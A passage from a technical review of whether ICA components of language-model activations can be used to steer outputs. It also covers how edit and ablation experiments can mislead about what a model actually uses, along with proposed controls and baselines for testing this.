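Nobody knows yet whether edits along ICA components change what the model outputs. Liu and Han mention "steering-style edits" as a use for the writing map, but the only edits they report results for are the probe tests. They describe steering as a promising next step, especially because ICA takes little enough compute to refit on a particular task's texts. Nobody appears to have published a steering test with ICA components since then. In a later survey, Barez and colleagues credit ICA with performance comparable to that of SAEs, but they describe no such test in their section on the method.

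The closest evidence comes from a study that used ICA to choose neurons and switch them off, and from work on image generators.

### Switching off groups of neurons

Brain researchers use ICA on scans to find "functional networks", sets of regions that are active together. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), Yiheng Liu (not the Sida Liu of *ICA Lens*), Gao and colleagues applied the same method to language models. They decomposed the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and counted each entry of an MLP's output as a neuron. GPT-2 has 9,216 of these neurons. FastICA returned ten components, and they kept only the neurons with large weights in each.

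They then masked those neurons in a copy of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned for the task. The table shows some of the results on AG News.

| Neurons masked | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.861 |
| Network 5 | 36 | 0.575 |
| Network 2 | 21 | 0.664 |
| Network 9 | 15 | 0.675 |
| Network 8 | 55 | 0.704 |
| Network 7 | 15 | 0.848 |
| Network 10 | 72 | 0.847 |
| All ten networks | under 2% of neurons | 0.556 |
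| Random neurons | 15% of neurons | 0.849 |

Masking four of the ten networks accounts for nearly all of the drop in performance, and masking any of the other six lowers performance by at most about two percentage points. So GPT-2's answers depend on some of the neurons that ICA picked out.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because it doesn't match the size of the neurons' outputs. Liu and Han cite earlier research showing that transformer activations contain a few outlier dimensions with much larger values than the rest. A method that keeps the neurons with large weights may well select these, while a random 15% mask misses any given neuron 85% of the time. A few neurons could explain most of the result. The sizes of the ten networks add up to 366 neurons, but 2% of 9,216 is only 184, so many neurons must belong to several networks. Masking an equal number of neurons with the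 largest average outputs would be a better control.

The results on a larger model look more like general breakdown. Masking ten networks in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lowered its AG News accuracy from 0.719 to zero. Guessing among the four topics would give about 0.25, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers. Liu and colleagues report that masking severely damaged the models' ability to write coherent text. They give a random control only for GPT-2.

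A reverse experiment kept the selected neurons and masked all the others. With 830 neurons left, GPT-2 still reached 0.846 on AG News. This result is hard to interpret without the score for 830 random neurons. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses the same idea to make models smaller, with a variant of ICA from brain imaging.

Masking neurons is also different from editing a component. A component gives every neuron a weight, but each network in the study is a list of only the neurons with the largest weights. Switching off a neuron removes everything it contributes, including its share of other components. The study therefore supports ICA as a way to find important neurons, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher moves an activation along a component.

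### ICA directions in image generators

Researchers have moved along ICA directions in generative adversarial networks (GANs) that turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. *OptGAN* (2022) applies ICA to the weights of the first dense layer in a text-to-image GAN and changes the latent code along the resulting vectors. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021) instead applies ICA to CLIP embeddings of face photos and projects the resulting directions into the face generator StyleGAN. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The labels for the *CLIP2StyleGAN* edits include "Elder/Grandma" and "Surprised/shocked/excited".

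These edits resemble ICA steering more than neuron masking does, because they move the latent code along a direction. But almost any large change to the latent code changes the image, so a labelled example can't show that ICA directions work better than PCA or random ones. In a language model, the edit would also be made at a middle layer, and later layers could be insensitive to it or cancel it out. Neither method decomposed the activations of the generator it edited.

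### A steering experiment

A good component to start with is the one for Turkish text in layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, because software can reliably recognise Turkish. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b* provides fits for all 26 layers, so nobody would have to run ICA again. Component numbers don't carry over between fits, however, so the researcher would first have to find the Turkish component in the released fit, if it has one, and check which side responds to Turkish. The experiment could then go as follows:

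1. Collect a few hundred English openings that have nothing to do with Turkey, and set some aside for choosing doses.
2. At every token except the opening marker, replace the activation h with h + a‖h‖d_j. Here d_j is the component's column in the writing map, and a is the dose in standard deviations, with the sign of the labelled side.
3. Generate new continuations at doses of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
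4. Measure the share of continuations in Turkish, their fluency, and the model's performance on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic.
5. Repeat everything with random directions scaled to the same length.

If d_j has a length of 0.021, which is the root-mean-square maximum for 2,304 components, these doses move the activation by 4% to 33% of its length. The researcher should also record the scores that real Turkish text reaches, to see which doses exceed them.

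Fluency needs a separate measure, such as the probability another multilingual model assigns to each continuation, along with a count of repeated phrases. Gemma's own probabilities would be misleading if it computed them with the edit still active.

A random direction drawn evenly from all 2,304 dimensions lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and later layers may barely respond to it. A stricter control is a random mixture of components, made by drawing a random list of scores, passing it through the writing map and rescaling the result. Such a mixture lies mostly along the same high-variance directions as d_j. If the Turkish component has a stronger effect than all 19 such mixtures, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 20. A component for another language would be a useful extra control, because an edit might only be pushing the model out of English.

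The reading direction r_j is also worth testing as an edit direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a similar experiment with probes, in which the edit pushes an activation along the direction that the probe reads. The reasoning is that this is the most direct way to change what the probe detects, so a failure would undermine the assumption that a good direction for reading is also good for writing. Comparing edits of equal length along r_j and along d_j, which keeps the other scores fixed, would show whether keeping them fixed affects the text.

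Average accuracy on the unrelated tasks can hide a lot of damage. If an edit corrects 10 arithmetic answers and spoils 12, accuracy falls only slightly, although 22 answers have changed. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) avoids this by counting improved and worsened problems separately, with newly generated text for every condition. It also checks both the model's next reasoning step and its final answer, which helps distinguish an immediate effect from one that builds up later.

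Layer 24 should suit the Turkish test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering between languages was difficult in middle layers, while late layers were sensitive to it for both language pairs tested. Those experiments used PCA directions to steer Qwen 3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct between English and Chinese or Spanish. The axes differed between language pairs, so a direction for Turkish might not work the same way when the starting language isn't English. The study also maps which combinations of settings change the language while keeping the text coherent and which make the text collapse. An ICA experiment would need a similar map.

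However, an edit in such a late layer might succeed simply by raising the probability of Turkish tokens, with little processing between the edit and the output. A second test with a topic component from a middle layer, such as the financial component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, would be harder to pass and more interesting.

### The baselines to beat

Beating a random direction would show that a component affects the text, but not that it is a good way to control a model. *Future projects* lists strong task-specific baselines as a requirement for practical steering. Results from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, support this requirement, since prompting and difference-in-means vectors both outperformed SAE steering.

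In the Turkish experiment, the prompting baseline could be a Turkish sentence placed before each opening. The released fit is for the base version of Gemma, which continues text and isn't trained to follow instructions, so asking it to write in Turkish may work less well. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on Turkish text minus the average on English text in the same layer. Each steering method should use the dose that works best for it on the openings set aside earlier, and all methods should meet the same minimum standard of fluency.

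Prompting will probably work better than ICA for a task as easy as switching language. ICA has a better chance of beating difference in means when labelled examples are scarce, because it finds its directions without labels and needs examples only to choose among them. A useful test would compare the methods with 5, 20 and 100 labelled texts and include the best-matching SAE feature, since a tie between ICA and SAEs on probing is weak evidence of which steers better.

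### Why steering vectors fail

Work on difference-in-means vectors shows that they are unreliable even when their average effect is good. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) examined them on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each dataset pairs answers that show a behaviour with answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

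Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found much the same on six newer models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the slope of a line. The horizontal axis is the strength of the steering, and the vertical axis is the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

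SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative activations)

where μ is the difference between the two means. The ratio correlates with steerability at 0.76, and at 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variance, so a good ratio still leaves plenty of room for surprises. The tests were also multiple-choice, and Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't check whether steering made free-form text less fluent.

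To find out why the ratio works, researchers built artificial activations around a known feature direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how well μ lined up with that direction (rank correlation 0.91), but only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33). This suggests that steering works when the vector is close to a feature the model really has, although the evidence is correlational.

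That conclusion plausibly carries over to ICA. A component should steer well if its writing direction is close to one of the model's features, and badly if it blends several. Braun's point about straight directions also applies, since editing a component always moves the activations along a straight line.

The predictors are harder to apply to ICA, because the same difference-in-means vector is used to separate the classes and to steer, whereas ICA computes scores with r_j and makes edits along d_j. A component's scores could therefore separate Turkish from English perfectly even if editing along d_j didn't make the model write Turkish. Nalagatla and colleagues found a similar gap between separating classes and steering with their sign patterns. A better pretest for ICA would check whether the activation differences between Turkish and English translations of the same sentences consistently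 point along d_j, which doesn't require generating any text.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a theory of why the same steering vector can work on some inputs and fail on others. It assumes that the difference between two representations combines several overlapping concepts. A steering vector estimated from samples then has a part along the ideal direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can push an activation into a region where steering has more or less effect. This argument does not depend on how the vector was obtained, so ICA directions could have the same problem.

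### Separating mixed vectors

If mixed concepts are part of the problem, splitting a steering vector into parts may help. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, did this with a small SAE. For one set of vectors, they paired each activation from answers about biomedical research with its nearest neighbour among activations from answers to general instructions, then trained an SAE with 16 features on the differences. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each feature's direction and had a language model describe how the text changed.

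In layer 20 of Qwen, the difference-in-means vector pushed answers towards a mix of topics, including immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. The SAE split it into four directions, for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. To measure consistency, Hiramatsu and colleagues had a language model name the main new concept in each steered answer, then computed how similar these concepts were across 128 instructions. On the biomedical data, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for the separated ones. The separated directions also did better on average in three of the four tests on a second dataset.

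Part of this improvement comes from keeping only directions whose effects matched their descriptions. Applying the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors accounted for some of the gain. Language models did all the interpreting and scoring, with no human labels to check them against.

The most relevant result for ICA is that replacing the SAE with singular value decomposition (SVD), essentially PCA without the centring step, gave comparable consistency scores, and higher ones in five of the eight tests. The sign of an SVD direction is arbitrary, so both signs were tried as separate candidates, much as Liu and Han treat the two sides of a component. The SAE's one clear advantage was that allowing more features gave finer concepts, whereas allowing more SVD directions did not.

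ICA could be used for this in two ways, neither of which anyone seems to have tried. One is to run it on the difference vectors themselves, in place of the SAE or SVD. The other uses an existing full fit and needs no new training. If v is the difference between two average normalised activations, then c = Rv gives the difference in the average score of each component, and

v = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

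A researcher could read the labels of the largest terms and subtract the unwanted ones. For instance, if the Turkish texts came mostly from news sites, the vector might include a component for news reports, and subtracting that term should leave a vector that changes the language without making the text sound like journalism. The method would be of little use if steering vectors were spread over hundreds of components. Computing c for a few existing vectors would show whether they are.

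## When does an edit show that the model uses a component?

If the Turkish steering experiment worked, it would show that pushing Gemma's activations along one component can change the output language, but not that Gemma relies on that component when it continues a Turkish text normally. Two weaker claims are also easy to confuse with the claim that a model uses a component. The table lists all four claims, with the financial component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small as the example.

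| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A decoder of any complexity recovers it from activations on new text | Some function of the activation at "bank" tells a lender from a riverbank |
| A probe can read it | A simple classifier recovers it | A logistic regression on the financial score does the same |
| An edit moves a probe | Change the score, then run the probe again | Removing the financial score makes the probe answer "riverbank" |
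| The model uses it | Change the score within its normal range, let the model run on, and compare the output with a prediction and with control edits | Removing the financial score makes words such as "loan" less likely later in the sentence |

Liu and Han's experiments show only that edits change a probe's output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often claim more than their evidence supports, and they illustrate this with refusal. If a probe on some layer predicts whether a chatbot will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the layer's activations produces more refusals, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is "the" refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks.

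### A component that the model ignores

A component can pass every other test and still have no effect on later layers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first component has the reading direction (2, 0) and the writing direction (0.5, −0.5). Suppose the later layers depend on the activation h only through u·h, with u = (1, 1).

| Edit | Activation | First score | u·h |
|---|---|---|---|
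| None | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 2 |
| Set the first score to zero | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Reverse the first score | (−1.5, 3.5) | −3 | 2 |
| Project out the reading direction | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |

Ablating the first component moves the activation from (1.5, 0.5) to (0, 2), and a probe's reading of the first score falls from 3 to 0. But the output, u·h, stays at 2. Setting the score to any other value would also leave the output unchanged, because the edit moves the activation along (0.5, −0.5) and u·(0.5, −0.5) = 0. The probe reads the score perfectly and the edit changes that reading, but the output doesn't depend on the score.

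Projecting out the reading direction is an incorrect edit because it brings the first score to zero but also changes the second score, which is what the later layers read in this example. Someone who made that edit would see the output change and wrongly conclude that the model uses the first component.

A similar product approximates the effect of an edit in a real model, where the later layers aren't linear. Let g be the gradient of an output logit with respect to h. A small change Δs in the score of component j then changes the logit by about ‖h‖Δs(g·d_j). One backward pass gives g, which is enough to estimate the effect for all 768 components. The estimate will be poor for a large edit, such as removing a score of −22, but it takes little compute and can be used to choose which components to test properly.

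Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe the general case, in which one part of the activation space contains a representation but the later layers use only the other part. They consider this a practical risk because, with enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out some simple property that the network never uses.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, found a related case in real models, where the edit also changed the output. They studied the choice between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Language models tend to repeat whichever structure they have just read, especially when that structure is unusual for its verb. Zhou and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that repeat one structure and added the resulting steering vector to Llama 2 13B's activations on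 a new sentence.

The vectors contained an error signal, which measures how far the structure departed from the verb's usual preference. From layer 15 onwards, flipping this signal changed the model's later preference as an error-driven account predicts. But adding the unedited vectors did not reproduce the stronger effect that unusual combinations of verb and structure have in an ordinary prompt. So although editing the error signal changed the model's preference, the unedited vectors did not act through that signal.

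Zhou and colleagues claim this result only for their own method of extracting vectors, which used a single token position. They compute the error signal by taking the verb's preference, a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting 0 or 1 depending on the structure. Much of the signal's variation therefore comes from the structure, so flipping the signal may largely swap one structure for the other.

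### Independence in the text or in the network

A more basic reason to doubt that ICA components are units of the model's computation is that ICA uses only the distribution of activations at one layer. Any independence it finds is a property of the data. The fit, like a TPP score, would be the same if every later layer had random weights.

The component may even come from the text more than from the network. The word "after" is fairly rare, so any network that gives different words different vectors is likely to have a heavy-tailed direction for it, even before training. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem with word meanings. Counts of which words occur together already contain rough linear directions for gender or for countries and their capitals, so we learn little about a network by finding these directions inside it if it takes those counts as input.

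But this explanation fits some components much better than others. One Gemma component responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives it has just introduced. No single word carries that information, so the network must have combined several words to produce it. Training would be unlikely to build such a direction if it never helped to predict the next token. SAE directions also have heavy tails, which suggests that these tails are not just a product of the ICA objective.

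Both arguments are plausible, and three experiments would help decide between them:

1. Run ICA on the same text in an untrained copy of the model. Any component that comes back with the same label owes nothing to training. The "after" component would probably return, and the one for two alternatives probably wouldn't.
2. Fit ICA to what a layer adds to the residual stream instead of to the residual stream itself. Liu and Han propose this as future work, since their present fits show what information a layer contains and not what the layer changed.
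3. Make edits of equal size along single components and along random mixtures of components, and compare the effects on later layers. If the network computes with the components, a single-component edit should affect fewer attention heads and fewer output words than a mixture does.

Only the comparison of edits tests whether the model uses a component. A network can build a feature in layer 3 and use it only in layer 4. If no later layer removes the feature, it stays in the residual stream, and ICA would still find it in layer 10, where the network no longer uses it.

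### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An edit can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a version with simple numbers, an input x gives the hidden units h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Without an edit, the output equals x and comes entirely through h₃.

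With x = 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with x = 3 they are (3, 0, 3). Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but replace the hidden units' component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from the x = 3 run. The hidden units become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, the same as for x = 3. This direction combines h₁, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with h₂, which could affect the output but is always zero in unedited runs. It doesn't involve h₃, though copying h₃ alone also changes the output to 3.

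The paper suggests two checks. The first is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest. In this example, the rest is h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the output stays at 1 and the effect disappears. The second is to compare how much ordinary examples vary along the two parts. Researchers don't always agree on which real cases fit this pattern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions one that Makelov and colleagues attribute to a dormant pathway, though Wu and colleagues dispute this.

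ICA partly protects against the pure form of this illusion. A component's writing direction, d_j = Σr_j, depends on the covariance of the activations, so it has no part along a direction in which the activations never vary. In the toy network, no ICA edit would change h₂. But an unusual combination of scores could switch on a dormant pathway. Suppose a neuron in Gemma responds only when the Turkish component and the components for some English word are all high at once, which almost never happens in ordinary text. Raising the Turkish score on that English word would activate the neuron, changing the output through a part of the network that plays no role in writing Turkish.

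A very large effect is not necessarily better evidence than a moderate one. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that copying it from one run to another also transfers the answer. Copying this direction often changes the output more than copying the whole activation, which includes that direction. For movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying a single DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input.

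They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part's effect can therefore exceed the whole's only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. The excess came mostly from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

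The same addition works for ICA, although its writing directions aren't perpendicular. In a full fit, the writing map expresses the difference between two normalised activations as a sum of one term per component. If swapping the whole activation raises a logit by 2, one component might contribute +5 while all the others together contribute −3. The +5 doesn't mean that this component isolates the concept better than the whole activation.

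ICA finds its directions from the activations alone, so the fit doesn't select for large effects. But a researcher who tests 768 components and reports the one with the largest effect reintroduces some of that selection. It would be safer to choose the component on one set of sentences and measure its effect on another.

### Many directions with the same effect

Even a genuine effect of a sensible size can't show which direction the model uses. In the two-dimensional example, adding the second component's writing direction, (0, 1), raises u·h by 1, but so does adding (1, 0) or (3, −2). The later layers respond identically to all three, so no test on the output could show that the model uses (0, 1) rather than one of the others.

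Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that different vectors can have about the same effect on the logits. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. Adding a small vector v to the activation changes the logits by about Jv. If Jv₀ = 0 for another small vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ changes the logits in about the same way as adding v.

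The proof assumes that the network is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different values of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires the edit to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and the rank of J to be lower than the activation's dimension. The rank condition can fail, because a vocabulary is much larger than an activation and J could have full rank. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if J maps v₀ to zero on each one.

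Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the effective rank is low in practice, but they estimated it from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts. Covariance measures how much the activations vary in each direction, not how much a change in that direction affects the logits. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the two match.

They then steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct towards traits such as formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added. Classifier scores for the two sets of texts were almost the same, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But adding the perpendicular vector shifted the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering itself had, whereas a vector with no effect through J would not have shifted them at all.

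The experiments therefore support a weaker conclusion than the proof. Different vectors can get similar scores on a measured trait while producing quite different outputs. Two sentiment vectors had similar sentiment scores even though they pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54. The scores could also be similar because neither vector changed sentiment much.

This is still a problem for anyone who names a component after its effect on the text. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra constraints, such as independence, might restore a unique answer, though they didn't test any. ICA imposes independence, and if its mixing model holds, its components are unique except for sign, scale and order. But this constraint applies to the distribution of activations, and later layers may use a different basis from the one ICA finds.

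### When an edit misses a component that matters

An edit can also leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the component. The simplest reason is redundancy. Suppose a later neuron responds whenever the sum of the financial score and the investment score exceeds 3, and both scores are 5. Removing either one leaves a sum of 5, so the neuron still responds, but removing both stops it. A researcher who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair in a full GPT-2 Small fit would take 294,528 edits, so it makes more sense to test groups of components that have similar labels or are often active together.

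The information can also be present at other words. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz's movie reviews, two versions of a sentence differ in both an adjective and a verb. Copying the activation of either word alone at layer 2 moves the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the model still reads the other word. Li and colleagues add that several layers of a transformer may read and write the same representation, so an effective edit may have to change more than one layer.

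Later layers can also compensate for an edit. If removing a component makes the activation shorter, the normalisation step before the next block scales up what is left. A later layer might also recompute the missing information from the surrounding words. In both cases, removing the component hardly changes the final output, even though the component contributes to the ordinary computation. Measuring the layers immediately after the edit, as well as the final output, would help to detect this compensation.

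An ablation test can miss a component's effect if it uses the wrong sentences or measures the wrong outcome. Ablation does very little on tokens where the component's score is already near zero, so the test sentences have to activate it. The measured outcome also has to be something the component could affect. The citation component in GPT-2 Small responds to the full stop after a title in a reference list, so it may affect whether the model predicts a journal name next. A researcher who measured only whether the text stayed scientific would miss that effect. The change in the whole next-token distribution is a useful general measure to start with.

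### Swapping scores between matched sentences

Replacing a score with its value from a matched sentence avoids several of these problems, because the matched sentence gives the researcher both a realistic value and a prediction to test. For example, two sentences could end "bank and watched the", one about a riverbank and one about a lender. The next word should be more likely to be "river" in the riverbank sentence and "teller" in the lender sentence.

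The researcher then runs the river sentence, copies in different parts of the lender sentence's activation at "bank", and records how much the logit of "teller" rises relative to that of "river". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Copied from the lender sentence | Financial component matters | Redundant with others | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The financial score only | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
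| Every score except the financial one | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| A random mixture, edit of equal size | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Copying the whole activation shows how much of the difference passes through that token and layer. If it has no effect, a null result for a single component is very weak evidence about whether the model uses that component. Copying everything except the financial score distinguishes a redundant component from one that the model needs. The researcher should also run the swap in the other direction, from river to lender, and use many pairs of sentences, because any one pair will differ in more than the meaning of "bank".

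### Cause and isolation

A swap that changes the intended answer can also change others that should stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using facts about entities such as cities. In the Paris and Tokyo edit that Karvonen and colleagues use for SAEs, the cause metric measures whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and the isolation metric measures whether it still gives French as the language of Paris. The final score averages the two.

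Averaging the cause and isolation scores can mislead. Ideally, an edit that does nothing would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, while an edit that completely turns Paris into Tokyo would score 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so an edit that averages 0.6 may be only a little better than useless. It is better to report the two scores separately.

Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, and a version of DAS trained on several tasks at once performed best. This is a demanding comparison for ICA because DAS, unlike ICA, learns its direction from the effect of the edit.

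In the SAE version, a large dictionary offers so many features to select from that training might produce a mask that edits effectively even if the individual features are meaningless. RAVEL therefore needs a control with a random dictionary.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide such controls. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 features. The researchers used three baselines:

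- The frozen decoder keeps every writing direction random. Training changes only when each feature is active.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each writing direction move, but its cosine with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the reading directions random and trains the writing directions and activation thresholds.

The baselines scored 0.73 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL, and the fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. The two were nearly as close on sparse probing (0.69 and 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 and 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these metrics don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

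That conclusion is fair, but a match by one of these baselines doesn't always mean that random directions edit as well as learned ones, because training can change the writing directions in two of the three. The soft-frozen decoder's directions aren't fully random either, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. This is closer than the typical match between an ICA component and its nearest SAE feature, which had a cosine of about 0.43.

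The random rotation suggested earlier as a control for sparse probing is ICA's equivalent of a frozen dictionary. If edits along the randomly rotated axes did as well on RAVEL as edits along the ICA axes, with the same kind of trained mask, then searching for non-Gaussian directions would not have improved the edits. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a dictionary with a random part can score as well as a fully trained one, which makes this control more important for ICA.

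### What researchers have tried on ICA

Hardly any of these tests have been run on the ICA components of a language model.

| Test | Result for ICA components |
|---|---|
| Remove components and rerun the probes (TPP) | Liu and Han ran it on three models |
| Swap a score between matched sentences and measure the output | No published result found |
| RAVEL, with cause and isolation reported separately | No published result found |
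| Random rotation through the same editing test | No published result found |

Liu and Han compared ICA with random directions only on kurtosis. They used matched sentences only to read scores and did not swap the scores between sentences.

Most of what a first study would need already exists. The matched sentences are published, and the code that loads ICA components into SAEBench as SAE features should need little change to run RAVEL, which is part of that benchmark. A random rotation takes seconds to generate. GPT-2 Small may store too few facts about cities for RAVEL to work well, so Gemma 2 2B is the better choice, preferably with the later, full-size fits.
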